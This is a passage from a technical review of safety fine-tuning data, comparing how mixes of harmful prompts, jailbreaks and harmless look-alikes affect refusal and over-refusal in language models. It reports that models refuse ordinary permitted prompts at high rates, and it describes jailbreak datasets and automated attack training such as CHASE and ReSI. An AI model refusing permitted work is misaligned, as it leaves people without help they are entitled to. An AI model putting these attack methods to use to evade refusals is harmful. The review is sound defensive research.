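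A lack of general data seems the most likely cause of the over-refusal on plain prompts. Half of the examples in a mixed set here are harmful prompts with safe answers, compared with about an eighth in the WildJailbreak run on adversarial prompts, if the team didn't replace the plain ones it left out. Training on jailbreaks alone raised refusals of plain benign prompts to 32% on the 8B model, whereas the WildJailbreak team's harmful-only model barely changed on XSTest. It is less clear that general data helps with jailbreak-style prompts, since on its own it left over-refusal high in both the WildJailbreak ablation and the experiments by Xue and colleagues. It might still help when combined with adversarial benign prompts, by keeping refusal from becoming the default while the model learns to tell harmful jailbreak-style prompts from harmless ones.

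A model's own compliant answers push it only weakly towards answering, as the estimate above suggests. GPT-3.5's answers were new to Llama 2, so each taught it something about how to respond to that style of prompt. Similarly, *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered significantly more of WildJailbreak's adversarial benign prompts when trained on safe responses from the older Gemini 2.0 Flash than when trained on its own responses.

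*Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a large effect in the opposite direction. The team trained Qwen3-8B to refuse manipulative political requests and included harmless prompts from SafeChain to limit over-refusal. Replacing SafeChain's answers to those prompts with Qwen's own verified answers cut refusals on XSTest from 15.2% to 5.2%. However, XSTest has no jailbreak-style prompts, and the team says its datasets aren't perfectly matched. Their method also differs in penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour on harmless examples. Lee and colleagues also saw little over-refusal on XSTest after using LoRA to train small models on the models' own answers. So training with LoRA or on a model's own answers doesn't always cause heavy over-refusal, at least on plain prompts.

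The two studies differ on all four factors, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right. An experiment could vary three of the factors independently, using the same randomly chosen 1,194 harmful and 1,194 harmless prompts throughout. It would start from Llama 3 8B base or Instruct, add no general data or 20,000 general examples, and use answers from the Instruct model or GPT-3.5. With three seeds for each of the eight combinations, that makes 24 runs. Continuing each run well past one pass through the data, and testing the model along the way, would cover the fourth factor, training length. If adding general data brought the Instruct model's refusals back to their starting level, developers could keep a 1:1 mix and worry less about the other factors. If changing the answers had that effect, the harmless half would need answers from another model, or harder prompts.

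An easier first step would be to test the later checkpoints of the existing mixed runs. If over-refusal keeps falling as the model trains on the second half of the pool, the training was too short.

### The missing comparison

Neither study shows that the harmless prompts have to look like jailbreaks. Gupta and colleagues argue that plain benign prompts wouldn't help much, because over-refusal occurs on prompts with a jailbreak's structure. But they didn't train a model on jailbreaks mixed with plain benign prompts. Control can't be used to test this, since it contains no jailbreaks and so has little over-refusal to correct. The WildJailbreak ablation also didn't include a model trained on adversarial harmful prompts with plain look-alikes as the only harmless prompts.

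The argument is plausible, since general data didn't break the link between a jailbreak's style and refusal in the WildJailbreak ablation. But plain look-alikes are closer to harmful requests than general data is, and could teach a model to attend to the request inside the scenario. Researchers could test this without new data by alternating the jailbreaks in Hard with the plain benign prompts already in Control and comparing the result with Hard-Mixed.

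## Which harmless look-alikes correct which mistakes?

Adversarial benign prompts resemble harmful prompts in style, while other harmless prompts resemble them in subject or vocabulary. López-Ávila and colleagues compared three sets of this second kind when training Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation, such as propaganda and targeted persuasion, while still answering factual questions about the same political topics.

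The team generated about 40,000 manipulative prompts and instructed Qwen itself to write the refusals. With one attempt per prompt, almost 20% got no usable refusal. In one version of the training set, the team left these prompts out. In a second, it gave them generic refusals taken from other prompts, and in a third, it retried with firmer instructions until only 0.2% failed.

After four training passes through the third version alone, Qwen refused 84.8% of manipulative political prompts, up from 9.5%. Its rate of unsafe answers on three general safety tests fell from 26.3% to 0.1%. But it also refused 74% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 2%, even though all the training data was about politics.

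### Three kinds of harmless data

- **General compliance data** consists of 5,000 harmless prompts with answers from SafeChain. "General" only means that the prompts aren't specifically political. Jiang and colleagues took SafeChain's prompts from WildJailbreak, so these are look-alikes too, probably both plain and adversarial.
- **Boundary pairs** in this study are all political. In one, the harmless prompt asks what role the Australian Border Force played in a 2020 refugee policy, and the harmful one asks the model to argue that its enforcement was malicious. The team added about 5,000 of the harmless halves to the refusal data.
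- **Prompts with dangerous words in safe contexts** number 11,955. Examples include "shoot" in a competitive game, "morphine" in a chemistry course and "attack" in an analysis of an election campaign.

The team penalised drift from the original Qwen on harmless prompts, so the harmless data could only preserve what the model already did. That was enough here because Qwen originally refused only 2% of XSTest's safe prompts. This method would help much less with a model that over-refuses from the start.

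### What the boundary pairs fixed

To test the boundary, the team built another 1,539 pairs from a separate set of political prompts. Adding the harmless halves to the training data cut refusals on the harmless side of these pairs from 32.9% to 4.2%. Refusals on the harmful side fell from 91.9% to 87.7%.

The model stopped refusing about 443 harmless prompts and about 64 harmful ones, a ratio of seven to one. The gap between the two refusal rates grew from 59 percentage points to 84, so the model got better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones and didn't just refuse less. The starting mix probably already included SafeChain data, since models trained on refusals alone refused far more of the harmless halves.

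Whether seven to one is a good trade depends on the deployment. Some of the "harmful" prompts ask for ordinary political advocacy that many developers would want a model to write, such as an argument for disbanding Pakistan's army. The judge checks only whether the model refused, so some of the 64 may have received a balanced answer instead of propaganda.

The pairs may also have the same shortcut as WildJailbreak's plain prompts, which is that a model can tell harmless from harmful by whether the prompt is a question or an order. In both published examples, the harmless prompt is a question starting with "What" and the harmful one is an order ("Advocate that…", "Write a compelling argument…"). Testing on the held-out pairs wouldn't reveal this because they came from the same generator. A better test would include factual requests phrased as orders and manipulative requests phrased as questions.

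### Subject and vocabulary are separate problems

The boundary pairs barely changed over-refusal on XSTest. In a matched comparison after 12 passes, adding them cut refusals of harmless political prompts from 53.0% to 4.6%, while XSTest over-refusal stayed at 13.2%. In a second model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, refusals on the pairs fell from 82.0% to 28.7%, while XSTest over-refusal rose from 18.0% to 19.2%.

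SafeChain's prompts had the opposite strength, especially when Qwen's own answers replaced SafeChain's. In the version without the difficult harmful prompts, this replacement cut XSTest over-refusal from 15.2% to 5.2%, as mentioned earlier. In the version with borrowed refusals, it cut over-refusal from 25.2% to 4.4%. The table shows averages over two training runs with different random seeds, except for the untrained model.

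| Training data | Manipulative political prompts refused | Harmless halves of pairs refused | XSTest safe prompts refused | Unsafe answers, general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen) | 9.5% | Not reported | 2.0% | 26.3% |
| Refusals only | 83.6% | 63.6% | 70.0% | 0.2% |
| Refusals + SafeChain prompts, Qwen's answers | 76.0% | 31.0% | 3.0% | 20.6% |
| Refusals + SafeChain prompts and answers + boundary pairs | 74.8% | 1.8% | 9.0% | 19.0% |

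The model in the third row shows almost no over-refusal on XSTest, but it still refuses almost a third of the factual political questions. A developer who measured over-refusal only with XSTest would miss these refusals.

Most of the general safety gain disappeared once the mix included harmless data (last column). López-Ávila and colleagues say they can't separate this gain from the rise in false refusals. The loss is acceptable for their purpose, since they wanted a model that refuses political manipulation and otherwise behaves as before. But it suggests that training on political refusals made the model safer elsewhere mainly by making it refuse almost everything.

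A developer who wants general safety needs harmful prompts on general subjects. When Lee and colleagues trained the same model on such prompts, its unsafe answers averaged 5.6% on the same three tests, with only 1.2% over-refusal on XSTest.

As the team acknowledges, these comparisons are imperfectly matched, so they can't isolate causes. The two SafeChain versions share nearly all their prompts, but the team checked only Qwen's answers for refusals, so the versions differ in both the source of the answers and whether they were checked. The refusal-only row in the table also uses about 8,000 more harmful prompts than the two rows below it. XSTest over-refusal varied by up to 8 points between seeds. The drop from 15.2% to 5.2% is barely larger than that, though the drop from 25.2% to 4.4% is much more convincing.

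### Dangerous words in safe contexts

The third set targets refusals triggered by vocabulary. Its 18 prompt types include all ten XSTest types, plus others such as political metaphors, satire and policy jargon. Four types (words with two meanings, figures of speech, safe targets and safe contexts) make up 71% of the set.

Adding these prompts to refusal-only training sharply reduced over-refusal on XSTest, and by more than adding SafeChain's prompts and answers did. They also reduced it further when added to a mix that already had boundary pairs. However, the set had two advantages on this test, since it is more than twice as large as the SafeChain set and follows XSTest's own categories.

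The paper's text says that the dangerous-word prompts also lowered the rate of unsafe answers on general tests, but a caption says that they raised it from near zero. The caption is more plausible because refusal-only training had already cut unsafe answers to about 0.2%, leaving almost nothing to reduce.

### FalseReject and requests with two readings

Some harmless prompts are hard because a harmful reading is also possible. *FalseReject* contains 16,000 prompts of this sort in 44 categories, from insults to medical advice. Its team at Ohio State University and Amazon generated them in a loop:

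1. A language model lists the people, places, objects and concepts in toxic prompts from existing datasets.
2. A generator model uses the list to write a prompt that looks harmful but isn't.
3. A second model judges whether the prompt is really unsafe, and its feedback goes back to the generator.
4. Four other models try to answer the prompt, which survives only if at least one refuses.
5. A final model checks that the surviving prompt is harmless and sensitive enough to trigger refusals.

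The fourth step makes the prompts difficult. On average, eight models refused about 40% of the FalseReject test prompts, compared with 12% of the XSTest prompts. Human annotators checked the 1,100 test prompts, but the paper doesn't describe a similar check for the 15,000 training prompts.

Each training response names a safe and an unsafe reading of the request, then answers the safe one in detail, warns about the other and ends with a short summary. The team fine-tuned base models on 1,300 of these examples mixed with 12,000 general ones. For comparison, it trained the same models on general data alone. The general data was either Tulu 3, a broad instruction dataset, or OpenThoughts, a dataset of worked reasoning.

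| Model and general data | Harmless: FalseReject | Harmless: OR-Bench, hard subset | Harmful: AdvBench | Harmful: SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Tulu 3 | 57.4% → 98.8% | 44.6% → 64.7% | 100% → 100% | 94.7% → 95.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Tulu 3 | 65.5% → 99.2% | 53.3% → 77.5% | 100% → 100% | 91.8% → 94.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, OpenThoughts | 97.3% → 100% | 98.3% → 100% | 17.1% → 100% | 32.9% → 97.8% |
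| Qwen2.5 7B, OpenThoughts | 96.7% → 100% | 97.8% → 99.9% | 32.3% → 100% | 44.4% → 96.7% |

Models trained on Tulu 3 already handled harmful prompts well, and adding FalseReject mainly reduced over-refusal. Models trained on OpenThoughts answered nearly everything, and adding FalseReject made them far safer, even though all 1,300 added prompts were harmless. They probably learned caution from these prompts because every response also describes an unsafe reading of the prompt and declines to help with it.

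The scoring may overstate these results. A safe partial answer counts as a success on both harmful and harmless prompts, as does a refusal on harmful prompts and a full answer on harmless ones. A model that gave a safe partial answer to every prompt would therefore score 100% on both kinds without distinguishing between them, and FalseReject's responses train models to do something close to this. The share of full answers after training would show how much of the gain is real, but the paper reports only the combined score for the trained models.

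The gains were also much smaller on OR-Bench than on FalseReject's own test, even though OR-Bench was one of the datasets that supplied material for the prompts. Qwen2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B have identical OR-Bench scores to two decimal places, both before and after training, so at least one of those rows probably contains a copying error.

### How far the benefit spreads

In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three chat models on 500 examples: 200 harmful, 200 ordinary and 100 look-alikes. The look-alikes came from XSTest, OR-Bench's hard subset and PHTest, a machine-written set of harmless prompts. The team also tested on OKTest and CoCoNot, which contributed no training prompts. CoCoNot comes from *The Art of Saying No* (2024). Lu and colleagues describe its contrast test as 379 prompts that GPT-4 expanded from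 hand-written seeds.

The table gives the share of harmless prompts that the models failed to answer, before and after this training.

| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 20.0% → 10.2% | 24.9% → 10.2% | 30.2% → 19.1% |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 73.5% → 34.0% | 80.0% → 41.0% | 37.8% → 41.9% |
| PHTest | 45.0% → 9.0% | 35.0% → 8.0% | 14.0% → 14.7% |
| OKTest (not in training) | 24.0% → 7.7% | 28.0% → 6.0% | 36.0% → 25.3% |
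| CoCoNot (not in training) | 28.0% → 11.9% | 31.9% → 15.0% | 23.5% → 19.0% |

The Llama models also improved on both new tests. Gemma did too, but it did slightly worse on two tests whose prompts it had trained on. Safety barely changed in the Llama models and improved in Gemma. Chen and colleagues didn't train a version without the 100 look-alikes, so the 200 ordinary examples may have caused some of the improvement.

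Transfer was less reliable when Lu and colleagues added XSTest's 250 prompts to a much larger mix. Compliance on CoCoNot rose by about two points in all three models, but compliance on OKTest fell by two points in the two larger models.

Chen and colleagues also explain why a model can keep refusing a look-alike that its training data labels correctly. For a look-alike x, they define the preference for refusing as:

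m = log P(refusal | x) − log P(helpful answer | x)

One training step on harmful prompts, with learning rate η, changes m by approximately:

Δm ≈ η · ⟨g_refuse − g_answer, g_harmful⟩

Each g is a gradient, the direction in parameter space that most quickly increases a training loss. The angle brackets measure how closely two gradients agree. In Llama 2 7B, the harmful-prompt gradient agreed more with the gradient for refusing a look-alike than with the one for answering it. So Δm is usually positive, which corresponds to the spread of refusal that Lu and colleagues measured.

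Correctly labelled look-alikes have to counteract this push throughout training, which is consistent with Xue and colleagues' finding that prompts closely matched to refusal triggers work better. The content of the refusals also matters. Kim and Kim found 80% compliance on XSTest's safe prompts when explanations named the requested action, compared with 66% when explanations were generic.

### Look-alikes in preference training

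Preference training can use a look-alike more directly, by pairing a helpful answer to prefer with a refusal to avoid. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) built 3,000 such pairs in *EVOREFUSE*. They had GPT-4o add misleading context, sensitive words or extreme emotion to existing instructions. They then combined the most promising versions and favoured prompts that Llama 3.1 8B refused with high confidence. GPT-4o checked that each prompt was still harmless.

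The team then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on harmful prompts, alone or with one of several look-alike sets. Every training run in the table except the last used supervised fine-tuning.

| Training data | JailbreakV: jailbreaks refused | XSTest: safe prompts refused | EVOREFUSE test: harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 60% | 10% | 66% |
| Harmful prompts only | 81% | 55% | 98% |
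| + OR-Bench look-alikes | 70% | 10% | 44% |
| + PHTest look-alikes | 73% | 10% | 41% |
| + EVOREFUSE look-alikes | 74% | 7% | 25% |
| + EVOREFUSE look-alikes, preference training (DPO) | 67% | 5% | 23% |

On XSTest, all three look-alike sets removed the over-refusal that harmful-only training had added. They differed more on the harder test, but EVOREFUSE's prompts had an advantage there because the same method produced both the prompts and the test.

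Compared with supervised training on the same prompts, preference training lowered refusals of harmless prompts by only two points on each of these tests, but it lowered refusals of jailbreaks by seven. This looks more like the model became more willing to answer in general than better at judging which prompts are harmful. Wu and colleagues describe the loss of safety as modest, which is fair relative to the original model, since even the preference-trained version refuses more jailbreaks than the original. But adding look-alikes of any kind removed some of the resistance to jailbreaks that training on harmful prompts alone had added.

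### What each kind leaves uncovered

A developer can choose look-alikes by first finding out which harmless prompts the model refuses.

| Harmless data | Mistake it corrects best | Mistake that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary pairs | Refusing factual questions on a subject where some requests are forbidden | Refusing dangerous-sounding words on other subjects |
| Dangerous words in safe contexts | Refusing because of vocabulary | Refusing near the boundary, since adding pairs still helped |
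| SafeChain prompts with the model's own answers | Broad over-refusal on everyday look-alikes | Refusing factual questions close to the forbidden requests |
| FalseReject | Refusing requests that have both a safe and an unsafe reading | Refusing 23% to 35% of OR-Bench's hard prompts, in the two larger models trained with Tulu 3 |
| Adversarial benign prompts | Refusing anything written like a jailbreak | Some refusals of plain harmless prompts |

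The "best" entries depend on the tests used, and most of these sets did best on tests built like their own training prompts. None of the studies in this section measured refusals of adversarial benign prompts, so it is unclear whether boundary pairs or dangerous-word prompts would reduce those refusals as well. López-Ávila and colleagues already run WildJailbreak's harmful test prompts on their saved models, so they could check this just by adding the harmless ones.

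## Which adversarial prompts should go in, and do they protect against new attacks?

A model that learns to refuse one form of a harmful request may still answer the same request in a form that its training set left out. The WildJailbreak team's full-mix model, for instance, was much weaker against the DAN prompts than against attacks in WildJailbreak's own style. People keep inventing new forms, so no set can include them all. A developer has to choose some jailbreaks and hope that the model learns to refuse the rest too.

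### Wording, intent and tactic

*TRIDENT* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) introduces two training sets and distinguishes three ways in which harmful prompts can vary, which are wording, intent and jailbreak tactic. TRIDENT-Core has 26,311 prompts that vary in wording and intent, written by an uncensored model playing a wide range of invented characters. To make the 18,773 prompts in TRIDENT-Edge, the team rewrote Core prompts with six jailbreak methods, picked one rewrite of each at random, and kept it if it got past Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o-mini wrote the safe responses. Neither set contains harmless prompts.

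The team then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on versions of the data with less variety in either wording or intent. To reduce variety in wording, they either had a model rewrite the Core prompts in simpler vocabulary or picked out prompts that resembled each other. Every set had 3,000 examples. Average ASR over seven tests was 27% before training, 19% after training on either of these sets, and 12% after training on ordinary Core prompts. To reduce variety in intent, they used only two of Core's 14 categories of harm. That model did somewhat better in those two categories and worse in the others.

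The experiment on tactics compared Edge with two sets that each used a single rewriting method, here called A and B. A third method, C, is also among Edge's six.

| Test (ASR) | Before training | A only | B only | Edge (all six) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 19% | 8% | 7% | 2% |
| XSTest, rewritten with A | 41% | 12% | 20% | 3% |
| AdvBench, rewritten with C | 44% | 49% | 36% | 9% |
| SC-Safety (Chinese) | 35% | 23% | 8% | 8% |
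| StrongREJECT | 25% | 17% | 18% | 9% |
| DAN | 49% | 30% | 26% | 20% |
| JailbreakV | 45% | 28% | 24% | 19% |

Training on tactic A alone worked well against tactic A, but attacks with tactic C succeeded slightly more often than before training. Training on Edge cut that rate to 9%, but Edge's prompts included tactic C, so this doesn't show protection against a new attack. DAN and JailbreakV are fairer tests because other teams assembled them. On those, Edge beats the single-tactic sets by only 5 to 10 points.

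Even that lead may not come entirely from variety. Edge's rewrites had already worked against the model the team later trained, and the single-tactic sets apparently weren't filtered this way. Experiments by Gupta and colleagues suggest that choosing prompts by difficulty can lower ASR by itself.

Wu and colleagues also compared 3,000 Edge prompts with 3,000 from WildJailbreak, writing new responses for both in the same way. ASR averaged 7% with Edge and 10% with WildJailbreak. However, the WildJailbreak prompts averaged only 24 tokens, which is very short for a jailbreak, so the sample may have been mostly plain harmful prompts. On two other models, the sets were about equal against JailbreakV. ASR was 24% with Edge and 26% with WildJailbreak on Gemma 7B, and 26% with Edge and 24% with WildJailbreak on Mistral 7B. All these safety tests contain only harmful prompts, so they don't measure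 whether either set caused more over-refusal.

### Choosing prompts by the model's internal state

Two jailbreaks that look different to a person may be nearly the same to a model, in which case training on both is partly wasted. Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, collected 1,494 jailbreaks from 32 published attacks and recorded the internal state of Mistral 7B Instruct at the last token of each prompt. On a two-dimensional plot, prompts from different attacks often landed close together. (Points that overlap in two dimensions may still be far apart in others.)

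The team reduced each internal state to a point z with 25 coordinates, which kept 73% of the variation. It then built the training set S one prompt at a time, always adding the prompt farthest from its nearest neighbour already in S:

next prompt = argmax_{i ∉ S} min_{j ∈ S} ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖

For comparison, the team picked the same number of jailbreaks at random. The table shows how many of 2,000 harmful test prompts the trained model explicitly refused. The second test combines two to five tactics in each prompt.

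| Jailbreaks in training | WildJailbreak: chosen | WildJailbreak: random | Combined tactics: chosen | Combined tactics: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 141 | 125 | 174 | 169 |
| 60 | 388 | 376 | 382 | 363 |
| 70 | 402 | 379 | 540 | 515 |
| 80 | 437 | 402 | 690 | 660 |
| 90 | 452 | 437 | 824 | 795 |
| 100 | 498 | 461 | 940 | 905 |

The selected prompts did better than random ones in all 12 comparisons, but always by less than two percentage points. Doubling the number of random prompts from 50 to 100 helped far more, adding 336 refusals on WildJailbreak and 736 on the combined-tactics test. With 60 to 90 prompts, better selection helped about as much as adding ten random prompts on WildJailbreak, and only as much as adding one to three on the combined-tactics test. Still, selection takes little extra work once someone has collected the jailbreaks.

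Every run used two harmless prompts per jailbreak. Kang and colleagues fixed this ratio to make the budgets comparable and didn't test any others, so the experiment gives no evidence that 2:1 is a good mix. The number of harmless prompts also rose from 100 to 200 as the number of jailbreaks grew, so some of the gain from larger budgets may come from longer training. That would help explain why refusals on WildJailbreak tripled between 50 and 60 prompts, regardless of how the team picked the prompts.

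### Variety or number?

These two studies seem to disagree about whether variety matters more than the number of prompts, but they used very different numbers of jailbreaks. With fewer than 100, a model is still learning to refuse jailbreaks, and almost any extra example helps. With 3,000, more examples of the same kind probably add little, and covering different kinds matters more. The WildJailbreak ablation fits this, since adding more plain prompts barely improved resistance to jailbreaks.

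Some methods also seem to need hardly any variety. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that adjusts the strength of selected attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between tokens. Trained on plain harmful prompts alone, it rejected 96.4% of attacks on average and over-refused 10.3% of the time. Adding two families of jailbreak to the training set barely changed these figures, to 96.6% and 10.1%. By contrast, the WildJailbreak team's model trained only on plain prompts gave harmful answers to more than half of the disguised requests. Adjusting only a few components may make a model less able to tie refusal to a style of writing, so the *AttentionSwitch* result is probably weak evidence about ordinary fine-tuning.

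### How new are the test attacks?

Test attacks can resemble the training data even when they come from a different dataset. Researchers often train on WildGuardMix and test on WildJailbreak, or the reverse, but both sets draw on WildChat, and their adversarial prompts come from the same rewriting method.

Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, tried to measure how much this matters. They trained detectors on WildGuardMix to classify prompts as harmful or harmless, and tested them on WildJailbreak. They then built a subset of 412 WildJailbreak prompts that shared few two-word sequences with WildGuardMix. They say these prompts also used attack strategies absent from WildGuardMix.

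The six detectors trained on WildGuardMix lost between 2.7 and 4.1 points of F1 on this subset. Two public safety classifiers also lost 1.6 and 2.7 points, although according to the paper they have no overlap with WildGuardMix. So part of the drop probably comes from the subset being harder, and perhaps one or two points come from familiarity with WildGuardMix. The paper concludes that its best detector keeps a lead of about 2.5 to 3 points over the public classifiers, but the leads in its table are 1.5 and 0.9 points.

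The subset is questionable. The paper describes it as coming from the tenth of prompts with the least overlap, but a tenth of the official test sets would be only about 220 prompts. The paper also lists fictional framing among the strategies missing from WildGuardMix, which is surprising for a set made with WildJailbreak's rewriting method. Filtering by shared words can't remove similarities that come from writing prompts the same way. The result also concerns detectors, and a chatbot's learned refusals might depend more or less on familiar wording than a detector's judgments do.

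Other teams use weaker or stronger checks:

- *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* pools WildGuardMix's released training and test prompts and divides them again, so its test measures performance on familiar kinds of prompt.
- *HARC* (2026) confirms that its preference-training data shares no exact prompts with its attack tests, but the topics overlap.
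- Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, remove test prompts that share eight-token sequences with the training data, because some real users' jailbreaks appear in both.

All of these compare text. Two 2026 projects that generate their own training attacks take a stricter approach and keep whole attack methods out of training.

### Renewing the set

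Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, trained one model to attack Llama 3.1 8B Instruct without showing it any existing jailbreaks. Its reward multiplies two scores:

R = (success at getting past refusal) × (faithfulness to the original request)

A rewrite that loses the harmful request therefore gets almost no reward, which should keep many mislabelled prompts out of the training set. The team trained the Llama model to refuse the successful rewrites and tested it on five other attack methods. On average, the score for how useful its harmful answers were fell by 43.2%. An otherwise identical model trained on one fixed family of attacks did not generalise this way.

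The protection was uneven. On JailbreakBench, the model gave no harmful answers to direct requests or to two kinds of automated attack, but hand-written templates still succeeded 27.8% of the time. The harmless training examples were ordinary Alpaca instructions, and the model refused none of 100 new ones. Its refusals on XSTest rose, however, mostly on prompts involving fiction or role-play. This is a familiar problem, in which training on ordinary harmless prompts doesn't stop a model from refusing harmless look-alikes. The system can repeat the cycle of attack and training, but these results come from one cycle.

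*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs up to three rounds of attacks and training. In each round, automated attackers start from WildJailbreak's training requests and look for prompts that the current model answers harmfully. The system then tries several ways of training on the successful attacks. It accepts a new model only if the attack success rate falls and if both instruction following and compliance with harmless prompts stay within three points of the original model. If each model were compared with the one from the previous round instead, small losses could add up.

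If compliance with harmless prompts falls too far, the system writes a harmless counterpart to each harmful prompt that keeps the attack's style, and samples the harmless prompts two or three times as often. The mix can therefore change between rounds. DeepSeek's first two rounds used about four harmful prompts for every harmless one, while the third used nearly two harmless prompts for every harmful one.

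The table shows results before and after all accepted rounds. X-Teaming is an attack that adapts over several turns of conversation, and the system never trained on it.

| Model | Accepted rounds | WildJailbreak ASR | X-Teaming ASR | XSTest safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2 | 11.1% → 0.5% | 80.5% → 17.0% | 4.0% → 1.2% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 2 | 85.2% → 2.6% | 100% → 27.7% | 4.0% → 6.8% |
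| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | 35.2% → 0.7% | 98.7% → 37.7% | 3.6% → 1.6% |
| Safin-1 | 1 | 2.1% → 0.4% | 64.8% → 43.4% | 11.6% → 14.4% |

Over-refusal fell in two models and rose in two, by at most seven of the 250 XSTest prompts. Zheng and colleagues used 50 of those prompts to decide which models to accept, so the final figures probably understate over-refusal slightly. More importantly, they didn't measure refusals of adversarial benign prompts, the kind of over-refusal that adding jailbreaks increases most.

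The results suggest that any fixed set leaves gaps. All four models nearly stopped answering WildJailbreak attacks, yet X-Teaming still succeeded on 17% to 43% of the test behaviours. The evidence that adding new attacks closes those gaps is weaker. Safin's one accepted round apparently used existing WildJailbreak prompts and no newly generated attacks, yet X-Teaming's attack success rate against it still fell by 21 points. The system also used reinforcement learning on Qwen and Ministral but only supervised fine-tuning on DeepSeek and Safin, so comparing the models can't isolate the effect of new attacks. A direct test would train one model on several rounds of new attacks and another for the same amount on a varied fixed set, with the same harmless prompts for both.

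One clear advantage of fresh attacks is that they can target a particular model's weaknesses. Chang and colleagues gave the same safety training to 150 small models that differed in their pretraining data or random seeds. The most effective of 91 attack templates on one model was also the most effective on a model from another pretraining run only 27% of the time, even when both runs used the same data. But most of the weaknesses were shared. The tenth of prompts that most often got past one model worked about 93% as often on the other. A varied public set should therefore cover much of what a new model needs, and attacks on the model itself can find what the set missed.

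## Is there a best proportion?

Several developers have experimented to find the best mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Their published ratios differ, partly because they are shares of different totals.

### What developers disclose

In its 2024 description of Llama 3's safety training, Meta called all the harmful prompts it collected "adversarial", from direct requests to jailbreaks. It also collected "borderline" prompts, which are harmless but closely related to the harmful ones, such as one asking how to steal the spotlight from a friend. Meta's ratio of adversarial to borderline prompts is therefore a ratio of harmful prompts to harmless look-alikes.

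Meta reported that supervised fine-tuning worked very well when it balanced adversarial and borderline prompts, with a higher ratio of borderline prompts in the harder risk areas. For preference training, it experimented to find the best ratio of adversarial, borderline and ordinary helpful examples, and chose different mixes for different model sizes. But it published none of these ratios, and it measured the results on internal tests that outsiders can't run.

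The Allen Institute for AI discloses much more. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) lists the source of every prompt in its training mixes, and the institute did the same for Olmo 3 a year later. Both projects took their safety prompts from the same three datasets.

| Prompts | Tülu 3, supervised | Tülu 3, preference | Olmo 3 Think 7B, supervised | Olmo 3 Think, preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
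| CoCoNot | 10,983 | 10,983 | 10,227 | 927 |
| WildJailbreak | 50,000 | 26,356 | 41,100 | 5,616 |
| WildGuardMix | 50,000 | 26,356 | 38,315 | 5,338 |
| Safety set | 110,983 | 63,695 | 89,642 | 11,881 |
| Safety share | 11.8% | 15.0% | 4.0% | 5.9% |

Neither project breaks these numbers down into the four kinds of prompt. If Tülu 3's 50,000 WildJailbreak prompts are a random sample of the released set, they include about 9,600 plain harmful prompts, 9,600 plain benign ones, 15,800 adversarial harmful ones and 15,000 adversarial benign ones. WildGuardMix also covers all four kinds, but the *WildGuard* paper divides its 86,759 training items into 48,783 standalone prompts and 37,976 prompts with responses, which doesn't show how many there are of each kind. Many CoCoNot prompts aren't harmful, such as questions with missing information and requests that treat the chatbot as a person, so some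 of the set teaches models to decline for reasons unrelated to harm.

CoCoNot makes up about a tenth of each supervised safety set, and the other two datasets split the rest almost evenly. The Olmo team reused Tülu 3's safety prompts, so the similar proportions aren't independent evidence that the mix is good. Safety data's share of the full training set fell by two-thirds from Tülu 3 to Olmo 3 Think, mainly because Olmo 3 Think trains on far more mathematics and code.

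Prompt counts also don't show how many refusals a model is trained on. For Olmo's preference data, the team used Qwen 3 32B in thinking mode to write the preferred response to every prompt, and a much smaller Qwen model to write the rejected one. In the team's own tests, Qwen 3 32B refused few of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts, so the preferred response to many harmful prompts in this data is probably not a refusal.

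Neither project published an experiment on the proportions. When Lambert and colleagues removed all the safety data from the supervised mix for their 8-billion-parameter model, its average score on six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7, and most other scores barely changed. They say contrast prompts such as those in CoCoNot helped prevent over-refusal, but give no figures. The Olmo team added safety data to a base mix of 100,000 reasoning examples, but its published comparison covers nine tests of general ability and no safety tests.

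Later training can also undo the balance the supervised mix achieves. The safety score of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 fell from 93.1 to 87.2 after preference training and to 85.5 after reinforcement learning. The score of Olmo 3 Think 32B rose from 68.8 to 83.6 when the team extended its reinforcement learning. That stage had no dedicated safety prompts, although some of its chat prompts came from the Tülu 3 mix and may have included a few. A developer who tunes the ratio on the supervised model alone could easily choose the wrong one for the finished model.

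### Five models and six ratios

The most detailed public test of ratios, *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026), reports 130 training runs in Arabic on five models. Two of the models, ALLaM-7B and Fanar-1-9B, specialise in Arabic. The other three are Llama 3 8B and the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5.

The harmful training prompts came from BeaverTails, an English safety dataset that the team translated into Modern Standard Arabic and paired with refusals. The harmless examples came from a general Arabic instruction dataset, so the team didn't choose them to resemble harmful prompts. A 95/5 mix here means 95% general data and 5% refusals.

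The team tested the models on AraSafe, which has 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful prompts written by people, and measured the share of each that the models refused. A response can be neither a refusal nor harmful, so the refusal rate on harmful prompts and the ASR don't have to add up to 100%. Human reviewers examined 44 responses that didn't effectively refuse a harmful prompt and judged 25 harmful, 9 a mixture of refusal and help, 6 confused or irrelevant, and 4 a safe redirection.

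Models trained only on refusals came to refuse most harmless prompts within 30 training steps of 32 examples each. ALLaM, Fanar and Llama refused at least 96% of them by step 10 (320 examples), and both Qwen models refused more than 80% by step 30 (960 examples).

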